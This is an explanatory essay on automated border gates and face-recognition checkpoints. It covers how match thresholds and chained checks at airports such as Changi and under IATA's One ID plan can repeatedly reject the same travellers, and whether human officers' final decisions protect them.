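# Automated border checks: what happens to travellers whom the machine rejects, and whether a human final decision protects them

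## How an automated border checkpoint accepts or rejects a traveller

Automated border control uses machines for checks that a border officer would otherwise do in person. The most familiar form is the passport gate, or e-gate, a barrier fitted with a passport reader and a camera. It opens when the traveller's face matches the photograph in the passport's chip. Kiosks, cameras at boarding gates and phone apps do similar checks at other points in a journey. An automated checkpoint is any such device or app that decides whether a traveller may continue to the next stage without an officer acting first.

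Border agencies install these checkpoints mainly for speed. Frontex, the European Union's border agency, drew up its *Best Practice Operational Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems* (2015) with officials from ten countries. The guidelines treat quick passage as the aim and security as a condition that every system must meet. Gates let the same number of officers check more people, and some officers can then attend to travellers whom a machine cannot check.

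The machines also turn away people who have every right to pass. In *Facial Recognition at a Crossroads*, a report for the Canadian law clinic CIPPIC, the lawyer Tamir Israel (2020) described how face recognition was spreading to more points in the journey, and warned that its errors and racial biases can do devastating harm to individuals in some border settings. What happens to travellers whom the machine rejects, at that checkpoint and at later ones? Does leaving the final decision to a human officer protect them?

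### From the passport reader to the door

A traveller places the photo page of the passport on the gate's reader, which checks it for security features under visible, ultraviolet and infrared light. The reader also scans the machine-readable zone, the lines of capital letters, digits and chevrons at the bottom of the page. These lines give the traveller's nationality, date of birth and country of issue, which determine whether the traveller may use the gate. The reader also uses the printed characters to compute the key it needs to access the data on the passport's chip. If the print is too worn to read, the transaction stops and an officer takes over.

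Next the system tests the chip. It traces the digital signature back to the country that issued the passport to check that nobody has altered the data. It may also send the chip a challenge that only the original can answer, to detect a substitute. Frontex makes this electronic test the main document check because the face comparison is useless if the photograph on the chip is not genuine. The supporting databases need regular updates as countries release new documents and chips, and when the updates lag, significant numbers of valid passports fail the test.

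The system may also search databases for an alert on the person or the document. In Frontex's typical sequence, this search comes before the face comparison. *Automated decision-making and artificial intelligence at European borders* (Yang, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) puts the check on the traveller's authorisation, such as a visa, at the end.

Then the camera photographs the traveller. Software finds the face in the image and turns it into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face. It does the same with the photograph from the chip, compares the two templates and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a level called the threshold, and no other check has failed, the door opens. Otherwise it stays shut, or the screen directs the traveller to an officer.

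Some sites split the process in two. A kiosk checks the traveller's document and face and issues a token, and a gate further on checks only the token. A traveller who fails at the kiosk gets no token and so cannot use the gate.

### One photograph or a whole gallery

A passport gate uses one-to-one matching, which compares a live face with a single photograph, usually the one on the passport chip. Other checkpoints use one-to-many matching, which searches for the live face in a stored set of photographs called a gallery. Searching a gallery adds two sources of error. A person whose photograph is missing from the gallery cannot match, however good the software is, and each added photograph creates another chance of a match with the wrong person.

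If a search amounts to a series of separate comparisons, the chance of a wrong match grows with the size of the gallery. Suppose the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. The chance of at least one wrong match in a gallery of N strangers is then 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^N. This is 0.03% for a gallery of 300 people, roughly the passengers on one flight, and 63% for a gallery of a million. The formula is only a guide, because some search software works differently, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests face-recognition software from developers around the world. Operators can limit wrong matches by keeping the gallery small or raising the threshold.

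### What the threshold does

The system makes a false rejection when it fails to match a traveller to their own photograph, and a false acceptance when it matches a traveller to someone else's. In one-to-one matching, testers usually call the rates of these errors the false non-match rate and the false match rate.

The threshold determines how often each error occurs. In *Face Recognition*, NIST's Patrick Grother (2026) describes choosing it as a matter of policy for the system's owner. A score has meaning only for the algorithm that produced it. Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, using several algorithms. One from 2024 gave a score of 6803.72 and one from 2025 gave 0.4118. Both were strong matches, because fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would score as high. An algorithm from 2014 gave 2521, but 48% of pairs of strangers would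 score as high, so it failed to match the two photographs.

An invented example shows the trade-off. Ten genuine travellers use a gate and score 93, 91, 90, 88, 86, 84, 81, 77, 66 and 58. Five people carrying someone else's passport score 62, 49, 41, 33 and 20.

| Threshold | Genuine travellers rejected | Impostors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 5 |
| 55 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 5 |
| 65 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 5 |
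| 80 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 5 |

One impostor scores higher than one genuine traveller, so no threshold sorts everyone correctly. Raising the threshold from 55 to 65 stops the last impostor but also rejects one genuine traveller. Raising it further to 80 rejects two more genuine travellers and stops no more impostors, although an agency could not know that in advance. Better software reduces the overlap between impostors' and genuine travellers' scores, which changing the threshold cannot do.

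Border agencies usually set a limit on false acceptances first and tolerate the false rejections that result. As Israel explains, they consider admitting the wrong person worse than sending the right one to a desk. Because impostors are rare, nearly everyone the officer sees after a failed match is who they say they are. For example, if one traveller in 10,000 is an impostor and the software falsely rejects 1% of genuine travellers, then out of a million people the gates will reject about 10,000 genuine travellers and at most 100 impostors.

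### How accurate the matching is now

A 1% false rejection rate is realistic for a middling algorithm. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported in March 2026 that the algorithm ranked 112th on one of NIST's border tests, in an evaluation of more than 350, had a false rejection rate of 1.08% at a threshold that allowed one false match in a million. That test compares a live border photograph with an earlier border photograph. A passport gate's task is closer to a separate test, which matches visa application photographs against live border captures, according to ROC (2025), a developer of such algorithms.

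The leading algorithms do much better and are still improving. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), another developer, reports that its errors in NIST's one-to-many border test fell by more than 40% compared with its 2025 entry. According to Grother, a search with a recent leading algorithm will succeed every time if the right person is in the gallery, the photograph there is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image and its quality is adequate, with caveats for cases such as twins and covered faces. The remaining errors come mostly from very poor images, long-term ageing, children's faces and injury. Grother also lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk. This seems to me a large risk for travellers, because we can't infer much from the best laboratory score about a gate whose software nobody has replaced for years.

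Agencies that keep old software in service therefore expose travellers to error rates that the current rankings do not show.

Comparison also needs a usable image. Pose, light, expression and sharpness must fall within a workable range, which Grother calls the "capture envelope". Frontex records that in some countries strong daylight behind travellers turned them into silhouettes and may have caused many rejections. NIST notes that images can also be poor when nobody adjusts the camera for very tall or very short people. Engineers call it a "failure to acquire" when the system cannot get a good enough picture to compare. Frontex normally leaves these failures out of the false rejection rate, while Israel defines the rate as including them, so the published figures for two gates with identical performance could differ.

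### Other reasons the door stays shut

A referral means sending a traveller from an automated checkpoint to an officer, for any reason. A failed face match is one of several causes, and Frontex recommends a different response to each. Some referrals lead to a second-line check, which is a further examination away from the main control point.

| Cause | Typical reason | Frontex's recommended next step |
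|---|---|---|
| Failed face match | Score below the threshold | The officer watching the gates decides; a manual identity check or second-line check may follow |
| No usable image | Traveller moves, looks away or stands in the wrong place | Advice, then a manual check |
| Passport misplaced | Wrong position on the reader | Instructions from the screen or staff |
| Unreadable chip | Damage or another fault | Second-line check |
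| Ineligible traveller | Nationality, issuing country or age | Manual lane |
| Database hit | An alert that requires action | Second-line check |

The British government's guidance page *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)*, in its November 2026 version, also lists missing or invalid digital permission to travel, gate faults and questions about a child's relationship to the accompanying adult as reasons for rejection. It groups a changed appearance with wearing a hat or failing to look at the screen under "identification error", so that label covers both false rejections and capture failures. It also warns that Border Force, the agency that runs the gates, may not always explain a rejection in detail, for national security reasons. A traveller can therefore leave the gate without knowing whether the problem was with their face, their passport or a database record.

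The operational rejection rate is the number of these referrals as a share of the travellers who try to use the system. In 2018, by Israel's account, Germany's gates could not process about 5.6% of travellers. Face recognition accounted for 2.6 percentage points, reading the chip for 0.01, and other causes, such as a failed background check, for about 3. Perfect face matching would therefore have left more than half of the referrals. Some of the face recognition failures may also have been correct rejections, because the count includes any impostors whom the gates stopped.

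Canada's border agency found in 2017 that about 10% of travellers went on to secondary inspection, mostly after using its kiosks. It did not publish how many of them had failed a face match, which makes the total harder to use.

### Who watches, who receives and who decides

Frontex's guidelines rule out unsupervised gates. An officer, called the operator, watches the gates from a monitoring station, responds to alerts and looks for suspicious behaviour. In 2015 one operator typically supervised about five gates, and Frontex advised a maximum of seven for arrivals and ten for departures. It also advised operators to spend no more than 30 minutes at a time on surveillance when traffic was continuous, because attention declines. Britain has its own staffing arrangements.

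Other officers, called assisting personnel, receive the travellers whom the gates reject. They conduct short interviews, redirect people to a manual booth and escort some to a second-line check. Airport staff who help with the queue may also stand nearby, but they are not border guards.

Deciding on entry is a separate job, even where the same officer also does other jobs at the checkpoint. The final decision-maker is the person with authority to settle the case after the machine has given its result. Some systems also let the operator override a failed face match and let the traveller through. The protection this offers depends on what the operator can see and how long they have to look.

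A rejection at the gate normally leads to a referral, whereas a refusal of entry is a legal decision that a person may not enter the country, made in a form and on grounds prescribed by law. Under EU passport rules, which Frontex quotes, a failed match "in itself shall not affect the validity of the passport" for crossing an external border. Frontex also holds that automated and manual checks should generally reach the same outcome, so a genuine traveller whom an officer would admit should still get in after being rejected at the gate.

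Border officers refuse entry far less often than gates reject travellers. The EU's new Entry/Exit System, which registers non-EU visitors, recorded 66 million crossings and 32,000 refusals of entry in its first six months, according to Biometric Update's *EES records 66M border crossings in first six months despite rollout friction*. That is about one refusal for every 2,000 crossings, compared with roughly one referral for every 18 travellers at the German gates in 2018. The comparison is rough because the two groups of travellers differ and the crossings include departures, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most travellers whom a gate rejects still cross the border.

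Travellers who cannot use the automated checkpoints, whether once or on every trip, are in lockout and depend on the manual route, a staffed way through the same stage. The manual route is also Frontex's main fallback when a whole bank of gates breaks down. In 2015 the agency already expected this fallback to weaken, because there may be too few officers and booths to take over once gates become the primary means of checking travellers.

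## How one failed match can close several checkpoints

A traveller who needs the manual route once, at a quiet airport, may lose only a few minutes. The CIPPIC report predicted that most border systems would keep a human as the final arbiter. But it warned that, as machines take over more stages of the journey, people who fail the automated assessment "will be locked out of a growing range of automated checkpoints".

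The warning matters if the same people fail at successive stages and the manual route burdens them each time. Taken literally, it is nearly a truism, since people whom the gates reject cannot use them.

### How automation spreads from the door

In an automated gate, the result of a face comparison directly controls a door, and some gates hold the traveller in an enclosed space before directing them one way or the other. Israel points out that governments could automate decisions without gates, by ordering officers to follow the computer's answer or by giving them no other information. Gates make automating decisions easier because nobody has to stand at each lane.

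Officers then step in only in exceptional cases. Each intervention slows a lane that was built to save time, so the agency has a reason to let the machine's result stand. Agencies can resist this incentive by letting the officers who watch the gates override the machine.

Once a machine has identified a traveller, an agency can base other automated decisions on that identification. Brazil did so in 2016, when it installed cameras above the customs lines at 14 international airports. The cameras photographed passengers as they walked past, and software compared their faces with those of people whom a risk assessment had already flagged. Customs could search an innocent passenger because the risk assessment was wrong or because the software matched their face to the wrong person.

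Canada's kiosks also combined face recognition, used to verify passports, with a range of assessment tools, used to choose people for secondary inspection. The broadcaster CBC obtained an internal analysis by the border agency, which found that the kiosks sent disproportionate numbers of travellers from Iran, Jamaica, Chad, the Philippines and Nigeria to immigration screening when referral was optional. Purely manual referrals did not show the same differences between countries.

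Israel warns that bias in one automated tool can compound bias in another. But Israel could not establish that face recognition contributed to the Canadian pattern, because the agency withheld its error rates on national security grounds. The case is decent evidence that a kiosk can combine several automated judgements, but weak evidence about the effect of a failed face match.

The last step in the argument is that automating most checks frees staff for slower and more intrusive checks on the remaining travellers. Fingerprinting every departing passenger was too slow for the United States, for example, but became practical as a fallback when the face match failed. Israel also cites a 2018 plan by the US Transportation Security Administration to put the saved time into "other critical security tasks and biometric error resolution". The mention of error resolution weakens the argument somewhat,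 because the extra staff time could give a falsely rejected traveller a quicker correction rather than a longer interview.

Israel extends the argument to check-in, bag drop, airline lounges and car rental at airports. Airlines and other private companies often control these services, which limits the human safeguard, because a border officer may have the final say over entry but has no authority over an airline's bag drop.

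### The arithmetic of five checkpoints

Suppose a journey has five automated face checks, at check-in, bag drop, security, immigration and boarding, and each falsely rejects 2% of travellers. This rate is hypothetical, but close to the 2.6% of travellers whom face recognition stopped at Germany's gates in 2018.

If the failures are independent, a rejection at one stage does not change the odds at the next. With a 2% failure rate at each of the five stages, 90.4% of travellers (0.98^5) pass them all. The other 9.6% fail at least once, which is usually a small nuisance, and only about three in a billion (0.02^5) fail at every stage.

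Now suppose the same 2% of people fail every time. The gates then stop far fewer travellers, but they stop each of them at all five stages.

A mixed population is more realistic. Suppose 99% of travellers fail 1% of the time and the other 1% fail 80% of the time. The average rejection rate at each gate is then 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 80%, or 1.79%. A traveller in the second group has a 33% chance (0.8^5) of failing at all five stages and a 74% chance of failing at four or more.

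| Who fails | Rejection rate at each gate | Rejected at least once, per million travellers | Rejected at all five, per million travellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, at random | 2% | about 96,100 | fewer than 1 |
| Always the same people | 2% | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Mostly a small group | 1.79% | about 58,500 | about 3,300 |

The 80% is an example chosen to keep the arithmetic clear. Real failure rates vary by traveller group and algorithm, and few may be that high.

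An agency that published only the rejection rate at each gate would report nearly the same figure in all three cases. Telling them apart would require counting each traveller's rejections across the whole journey, which is difficult when different organisations run the stages.

In the mixed population, a first rejection also strongly predicts further ones. About 45% of the people whom the first gate rejects belong to the small group, so the average chance that the second gate will also reject someone turned away at the first is 36%, compared with 1.8% for all travellers. Staff at the first gate could spare many of them further rejections by correcting whatever caused the failure or by arranging a staffed route for the rest of the journey.

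### Why a shared photograph makes failures repeat

Some causes of a failed match, such as a hat or a bright window behind the traveller, can be gone by the next camera. Others, such as an old passport photograph or a facial injury, will still be there at the next gate. If every stage compares the live face with the same photograph, using the same software and threshold, a traveller who fails at one stage is more likely than others to fail at the next.

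Matching against a gallery can also fail because the gallery has no suitable photograph of the traveller. *Who's in the fast lane?* describes a face recognition system that Van Isacker observed at a Miami cruise terminal in June 2024. The system let disembarking passengers leave without showing an officer their passports. It failed for families with small children and for people without passports, because the government's database held no suitable pictures of them. These passengers joined a long queue to see an officer.

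One checkpoint can also supply the photograph for another. The World Economic Forum's *Singapore airport could use facial recognition to find late passengers* (2018) describes this arrangement at Terminal 4 of Singapore's Changi Airport, where the boarding gate compared each passenger with a picture from the immigration gate. A blurred picture at immigration could therefore cause a second failure at boarding. A passenger who saw an immigration officer instead might have had no picture for the boarding gate to use, unless staff took one. At first only Singaporeans, permanent residents and travellers registered with the immigration authority could use the immigration gate, according to OpenGov Asia, so the airport needed another arrangement for everyone else.

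Sharing a photograph also has advantages. A picture from an hour ago shows the traveller with the same haircut, glasses and age as at the boarding gate, so it should match better than a passport photograph from nine years ago. Sharing can thus reduce the total number of failures while concentrating the remaining ones on fewer people. Correcting a bad record once can also fix the problem at every later stage.

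A failed match can also affect the traveller's next trip. Under Australia's plans, as Israel described them in 2020, the country could store the verified image of a traveller whose face matched their passport at a gate, and later gates could recognise them without the passport. Someone who never matched would not get a stored image this way. Israel thought Australia might let officers enrol such people by hand, which would stop earlier failures from causing later ones.

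### Changi Airport's chain of checks

Singapore has automated its border more thoroughly than most countries have. The Immigration & Checkpoints Authority (ICA), which controls the border, calls automated clearance "now the norm" in *Advancing the Next Chapter of the New Clearance Concept (NCC)* (2026). Since May 2024, all arriving foreign visitors have been able to use automated lanes without enrolling beforehand. At Changi, Singapore residents and departing foreigners can clear immigration with their face and irises alone.

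Arriving foreigners and travellers in the Special Assistance Lanes, such as those with young children, must still show their passports, according to VietnamPlus' *Singapore fully implements passport-less clearance at Changi Airport*.

ICA (2026) reports that the authority cleared 244.9 million travellers in 2025, and that about 127 million of them (52%) did not present a passport. In some of those cases, a QR code from ICA's phone app, rather than the traveller's face, replaced the passport. People can use the code at the land checkpoints, which handled about 76% of travellers.

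The change cut average clearance time at the airport from 25 seconds to 10, according to the Bangkok Post's *Travellers clear Singapore airport immigration in just 10 seconds using new tech*. The saving is small for each traveller but totals more than 4,000 hours per million travellers.

The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Amendments to the Immigration Act to Support ICA’s Digitalisation Initiatives* sets out a plan to combine each departing passenger's digital identity and flight information into a single token. Checkpoints at bag drop, immigration and boarding would use the passenger's biometrics to retrieve the token. The law had to change because the airport operator needed passenger data from the government. Human Resources Online says the permitted uses include bag drop, access control, boarding and tracing passengers inside the airport for security. A border agency, an airport company and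 the airlines would therefore depend on the same token, and a fault in it could affect all of them.

| Stage at Changi | Who runs it | Automated check | Manual route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check-in | Airlines, with self-service kiosks in the airport's automation programme | Kiosk | Staffed counter |
| Bag drop | Airlines and the airport operator | Face against the passport at Terminal 4; shared token in the later plan | Staffed counter |
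| Immigration | ICA | Face and irises, for travellers who need not show a passport | Immigration officer |
| Boarding | Airlines, with the airport's gates | Face against the immigration picture at Terminal 4; shared token in the later plan | Airline or airport staff |

When Terminal 4 opened in 2017, staff helped the people who struggled with the machines. Some passengers gave up on the check-in machines and went to staffed counters, and others had to turn to staff at the boarding gate because they had trouble with the face cameras. How well this works on an ordinary day depends on how many staff remain, and automation at Terminal 4 was supposed to reduce their number. Changi Airport Group's *FAST transformation @Changi Airport* presented the end of manual identity checks as a gain in productivity. *Improving Productivity in the Air Transport Sector* (2017), published by the civil aviation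 authority, CAAS, reported that airlines using self check-in at the older terminals had saved up to 20% of their manpower.

The government has kept a role for officers at immigration. Josephine Teo, the minister who took the 2023 law through parliament, said that an officer might still need to see a passenger after the automated check (Aviation Week, *Singapore To Allow Passport-Free Biometric Immigration Clearance At Changi Airport*). ICA also tells travellers to still carry their passports, because officers may occasionally ask for them.

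It is less clear how easily a traveller can choose that route from the start. In *Debate on the Immigration (Amendment) Bill*, the opposition MP Giam asked whether manual counters would remain an option once new automated gates had replaced them all. Giam was thinking of elderly people whose dry skin leaves no usable fingerprint, wheelchair users whose irises a scanner cannot easily capture, and people whose irises change with age or cataract surgery. ICA now promises a "Digital-First, but not Digital Only" approach to registration and other services at its service centre, but the promise does not cover border lanes.

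Officers will also be further away at the next generation of lanes. From early 2027, people in cars at the Tuas land checkpoint will clear immigration without getting out. One officer will oversee several lanes through a dashboard with live camera feeds and talk to travellers over an intercom. Help could come faster because the officer need not walk over, or slower if several lanes need help at once.

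Singapore also provides a partial test of Israel's point about saved resources. ICA has moved officers from manual counters to profiling and investigative interviews, and refusals of entry rose by 38.3% in 2025, from 33,100 to 45,700, while traffic grew by 6.3%. ICA credits the rise to its officers' profiling and to a targeting centre that assesses travellers before they arrive. Its published examples include two men with forged work-approval letters and a man whom Singapore had deported in 2016 under another name, all flagged by the targeting centre. The saved time did go into closer scrutiny, but that scrutiny was based on risk assessments, and the figures do not connect any of the refusals to a failed face match.

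ICA detects few impostors. According to the same release, it found 223 cases of multiple identities and 37 forged or altered travel documents on arrival in 2025. If about half of all crossings were arrivals, that is about one case for every 470,000 arrivals, although some impostors presumably got through unnoticed. ICA officers therefore have good reason to presume that a failed match is a mistake.

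### One identity for the whole journey

The airline industry wants a similar chain that works across countries. The International Air Transport Association (IATA) represents more than 370 airlines, which carry about 85% of global air traffic. Under IATA's One ID plan, a passenger stores digital credentials, such as a copy of the passport, in a phone wallet. Before travelling, the passenger shares them with the airline, which checks that the passenger has the right documents. At the airport, cameras recognise the passenger at each stage. More than 50 airlines and 40 airports have taken part in trials or implementations.

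The plan covers the journey from booking to arrival and back. IATA (2024) lists "differentiated handling at border and security checkpoints", based on checks before travel, as one of the plan's benefits. Israel had warned that agencies would attach further decisions to identification, and the industry presents this as an advantage.

In April 2026 IATA (2026) announced that three trials had shown contactless international travel to be "already achievable". According to IATA's *Data and Technology Proof of Concept (PoC) Position paper* (2026), Hong Kong, Auckland and London Heathrow used their live airport systems, but the part at Tokyo's Haneda took place in a laboratory, and the test from Bangalore to Doha involved no real flight. The trials showed that different wallets and airport systems can work together. Measuring how often these systems reject genuine passengers would take many more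 journeys.

One ID allows one-to-one matching against the photograph in the passenger's phone wallet, and one-to-many matching against a gallery in the airport's identity system. According to the position paper, the result of either is "pass or fail, with manual fallback available". That phrase does not specify who staffs the fallback, or whether security would accept a pass given by a human at bag drop.

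Many airport systems work in isolation, so a passenger who has enrolled with one airline may have to enrol again with another. IATA wants to end this, and most passengers would be glad. But separate enrolments also give a person with a bad photograph another chance to be matched at each airline. A single identity removes that accidental protection unless someone can correct the record. IATA's design does limit how long a fault lasts in a gallery, because the airport deletes the passenger's data once it is no longer needed, for example when the flight leaves. The same passport photograph would still be in the passenger's wallet for the next trip.

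IATA promises that paper-based alternatives will remain available so that all travellers can use the system. According to the position paper, digital and traditional processes will coexist during the transition, but older systems will gradually disappear. Passenger Terminal Today's *How digital identity credentials are creating a new era of air travel* mentions manual processing for travellers who opt out. Those travellers know beforehand that they will need a staffed desk and can arrive early, whereas a passenger whom the camera rejects finds out at the gate.

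### When a referral costs only minutes

Supporters of automation think it is right to keep staffed desks for exceptions. Sutcliffe's *Securing the Border of the Future* argues that automated control should be the default, with manual intervention for the few anomalies that technology cannot resolve. Sutcliffe leads border technology at Fujitsu, which has a commercial interest in automation, but the argument does not depend on that interest. At current passenger numbers, returning to fully manual checks would cause queues of several hours and force transport operators to cut routes. Sutcliffe also concedes that automation has left officers less time to assess risks and ask questions, and wants better tools to make up for it.

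On this view, lockout is a grand name for a short wait at an officer's desk.

The totals support this reply. With Changi's saving of 15 seconds per traveller and a hypothetical rejection rate of 1%, the gates save more time than they lose as long as rejected travellers lose less than 25 minutes each on average. Even five manual checks in a row could stay under that limit. IATA's worked business case assumes 240 seconds for a manual check and 3 seconds for a digital one, so five manual checks would take 20 minutes, not counting queues.

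Queues are the problem, because a desk takes far longer per person than an automated lane. IATA assumes 3 seconds per person at a lane and 240 at a desk, so a lane can handle 1,200 people an hour and a desk can handle 15. A lane running at full capacity therefore fills one desk if it rejects 1.25% of travellers. Waiting times rise steeply before that point. In the standard model of a single desk with random arrivals and service times, the average wait before service is 8 minutes when 10 people arrive per hour (a rejection rate of 0.83%) and 56 minutes when 14 do (1.17%).

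A real airport would open a second desk if it had someone to staff it. But the business case for automation includes staff time saved at desks, and IATA cites case studies in which airports cut staff costs by up to 11%. If operators save money by employing fewer people, the manual route will have the least spare capacity when a flight is full. Redeploying officers, as in Singapore, at least keeps trained staff on site.

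So the reply is true where every automated stage has a nearby staffed desk with spare capacity at the busiest hour, and where the person at the desk can let the traveller through. At a bag drop or a boarding gate, that person usually works for an airline or its contractor. The next checkpoint also has to accept their decision, which they could record by replacing the faulty photograph or marking the passenger as verified. Otherwise a passenger whose match keeps failing has to prove their identity again at each stage.

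Staff must also treat the referral as a probable error, and the industry's attitude is not entirely reassuring. Van Isacker told border experts about airlines that had made it hard to board flights to Britain with a European identity card. The vice-president of a face recognition company replied that it sounded like an attempt to make a point, and wondered why anyone would not carry a passport and use the gates. This was only one conversation, and it concerned a choice of document, not a failed match. But an officer with the same attitude would question a falsely rejected traveller for longer than necessary.

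Finally, the consequences of a delay depend on when it happens. A traveller delayed 20 minutes on arrival gets home 20 minutes late, but the same delay before departure may have no effect or may make them miss their flight.

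## Which travellers are rejected repeatedly

A series of checkpoints is hardest on travellers who fail at one after another. Some fail because they no longer look like their passport photographs. Others have faces that current software can match, but the camera is too badly lit or placed to capture them properly. Some cannot use the gate at all, because the lane is too narrow for their wheelchair or they are below the operator's minimum age. These causes need different remedies. For example, a new photograph helps someone whose face has changed, but not someone whose face is in shadow at the gate.

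### Faces that have changed since the photograph

Surgery or an injury can change a traveller's face so much that it no longer matches the passport photograph. A new passport should fix this once the face has healed. People who have had a facial difference since birth already have photographs that show it, so the machine must be rejecting them for another reason. The developers may have trained the software on too few such faces.

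Face Equality International, an alliance of organisations that support people with facial differences, has published travellers' accounts of these failures. Face recognition failed twice for one traveller, once at an American airport, where the officer asked a colleague for a second opinion on whether the face matched the document. Another asks friends and relatives to go through the gate after them, so that they are not separated if it stays shut. A third described long delays at quiet times, when officers were relying on the gates. A traveller can wait a long time even at an empty airport if nobody is at the desk, although queueing calculations predict the worst waits at busy hours.

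The accounts are good evidence that some travellers are rejected often enough to plan for it. They do not give a failure rate, and the travellers often had to guess why they were rejected because the gate gave no reason.

Ageing affects some travellers faster than others. Grother presented a test in which a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI searched a gallery of 1.6 million border photographs. Ten years after the first photograph, it missed 15.5% of the girls and 22.3% of the boys who were young teenagers in that photograph. Accuracy was best for people aged 30 to 60, and misses rose only slowly as the gap between photographs grew from 10 to 15 years. Some other algorithms did much better.

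These rates come from one-to-many matching, so they do not apply to passport gates. Many countries also limit children's passports to five years, so gates will rarely have to compare a traveller with a ten-year-old photograph of a 13-year-old. The pattern by age probably does apply, so someone who gets a ten-year passport at 16 is more likely to have trouble in its last years than someone who gets one at 40.

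Face recognition has known accuracy problems with children, so Canada's passport office does not run it on photographs of applicants under 16, according to the *Study of the Government of Canada's Use of Biometrics*. The study is by the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), the independent body that reviews Canada's security agencies.

### Skin tone, height and the camera

False rejections and false matches have different causes, though discussions of racial bias in face recognition often mix them. NIST finds that false rejections depend strongly on image quality. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and too much light can overexpose fair skin. False matches also vary between groups, even when the photographs are excellent, because some algorithms give higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from certain groups.

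False match rates can differ greatly between groups. For one recent algorithm in Grother's presentation, the chance of a false match between two men aged 20 to 35 was about 1 in 24,000 if both were born in Poland and 1 in 1,550 if both were born in Ghana. At a passport gate, that fifteenfold difference makes it easier for a Ghanaian impostor to use another Ghanaian's passport, but it does not mean the gate rejects genuine Ghanaian travellers more often. Where a system searches a watchlist, however, a false match can get an innocent person searched or questioned.

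NIST publishes a separate table of false rejection rates, last updated in March 2025. The rates come from comparing medium-quality airport immigration photographs with good reference portraits, at a threshold that allows one false match in 100,000. For each algorithm, the table lists the rates for the best and worst regions of birth and the ratio between them. An agency can therefore check a product for uneven results before buying it. But region of birth is a rough stand-in for skin tone, and no laboratory table can account for the lighting at a particular airport.

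A dark-skinned traveller who is rejected because the camera exposed their face badly may pass at the next airport if the light is better there, whereas a new scar can cause problems at any airport. But if an airport installs the same camera and lamp at every stage, the same person can fail at all of them. Asylum seekers with darker skin had this problem with phone cameras too when they used the American border app CBP One.

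Height matters because a camera above or below the face photographs it at an angle. Grother gives a workable range of about 5 degrees up or down. At a distance of one metre, the lens must therefore be within about 9 centimetres of eye level. If a wheelchair user's eyes are 40 centimetres below the lens at that distance, the angle is about 22 degrees. A camera that moves up and down solves this, as does tilting the head back, for people who can.

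The newest software is better at recognising tilted faces. Grother used ten algorithms to search for a 2004 portrait of himself among portraits of 12 million other people. They found it with high scores even from photographs in which his head was tilted by 40 and 55 degrees. The test covered only one man's face, but it suggests that steep angles now cause failures mainly where the software is old or the camera misses part of the face.

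Some travellers never reach the camera, so better software cannot help them. A lane that is too narrow or a passport reader that is too high excludes the same wheelchair users every time, and a minimum age or height excludes the same children. The operational rejection rate, as Israel defines it, should include these travellers because it counts everyone sent to manual processing for any reason, whereas a count of failed attempts at the gate would miss them.

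### When the fallback is a fingerprint

Some border systems check fingerprints as well as faces, or use them when the face match fails. Yang and colleagues note that fingerprint readers can work badly for children and for people with worn fingertips, such as some guitarists. Older travellers can have trouble with both checks, because they are outside the age range in which face recognition works best and are more likely to have dry or worn skin.

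NSIRA reports that Canada's airport kiosks made 300,033 referrals to secondary inspection in the 2020–21 fiscal year, 28,998 of them (9.7%) under a code for fingerprint verification. The code covers checks that were incomplete or inconclusive as well as those that found no match, so worn fingers explain only part of the total. We also can't calculate a failure rate without the number of fingerprint checks.

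An unreadable fingerprint can damage a person's credibility. Israel quotes field research by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, which found that officials tended to assume people with unreadable fingerprints were trying to avoid giving them. The research concerned applicants whom the authorities were registering, not holidaymakers at a gate. But officers anywhere could easily make the same mistake, because a failed reading may look the same on screen whether the cause is damaged skin or a deliberate attempt to defeat the scanner.

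### Canada's kiosks and the gap between countries

Canada's Primary Inspection Kiosks are a useful case because journalists and reviewers have obtained many of the Canada Border Services Agency's (CBSA) internal figures. The kiosks processed 21.9 million people at ten airports in 2019. Each kiosk photographs the traveller, compares the picture with the one on the passport chip and sends a match score to the CBSA, which applies its own threshold. The kiosk then prints the result on a receipt in a code that the traveller cannot read.

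An officer takes the kiosk's receipt, which includes the new photograph. After a failed match, the officer can correct an obvious mistake, ask more questions or send the traveller to secondary inspection. In one case, two people were travelling together and the kiosk photographed the same one twice.

The internal study that CBC reported in 2019 found that a visitor from Jamaica was ten times as likely as one from Denmark to be sent to secondary inspection, according to 610 CKTB's *CBSA study shows people treated differently at airports*. In 2018, CTV News' *Air travellers from Middle East, Africa, Caribbean more likely to face secondary* reported that officials had pulled aside for customs inspection more than 13% of passengers with Middle Eastern passports and 11% of those with African or Caribbean ones, but 2.7% of EU citizens.

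The agency denied that this was profiling. In response to the CTV report, CBSA (2018) called the interpretation of the figures "misleading and superficial". It later said in response to the CBC report that its own analysis had found no systematic evidence of bias, and that people from different countries travel for different reasons. More Iranians arrive to settle, for example, while more Icelanders arrive as tourists. This plausibly explains referrals that the rules require, such as those for paperwork, but it is less convincing for the optional referrals in which CBC found the gap.

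Face matching is only one of several ways in which a traveller can end up in secondary inspection:

| Reason for referral | What triggers it | Role of the face match |
|---|---|---|
| Random check | Chance | None |
| Mandatory check | A customs declaration, missing paperwork or an alert | None |
| Past customs offence | A points score that sets the odds of referral on later trips | None |
| Fingerprint check | No match, or an incomplete or inconclusive result | None |
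| Risk indicators | A targeting system or an officer's judgement | Possibly indirect |
| Failed face match | An officer's decision after reading the receipt | Direct |

The points score can produce repeated referrals without any error in recognition. Israel cites a 2016 Federal Court case brought by a traveller named Dhillon, who complained of frequent secondary examinations. The agency's computer gave points for each recorded offence, and the total was the percentage chance of referral on each later entry, so someone with 20 points would face a 20% chance every time. The court did not accept that the inconvenience was a significant harm.

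Risk indicators may also contribute to the gap between countries. NSIRA's *Review of Air Passenger Targeting by the Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA)* found that some indicators the agency used to select passengers distinguished between people on prohibited grounds of discrimination, and that the agency could not consistently justify them.

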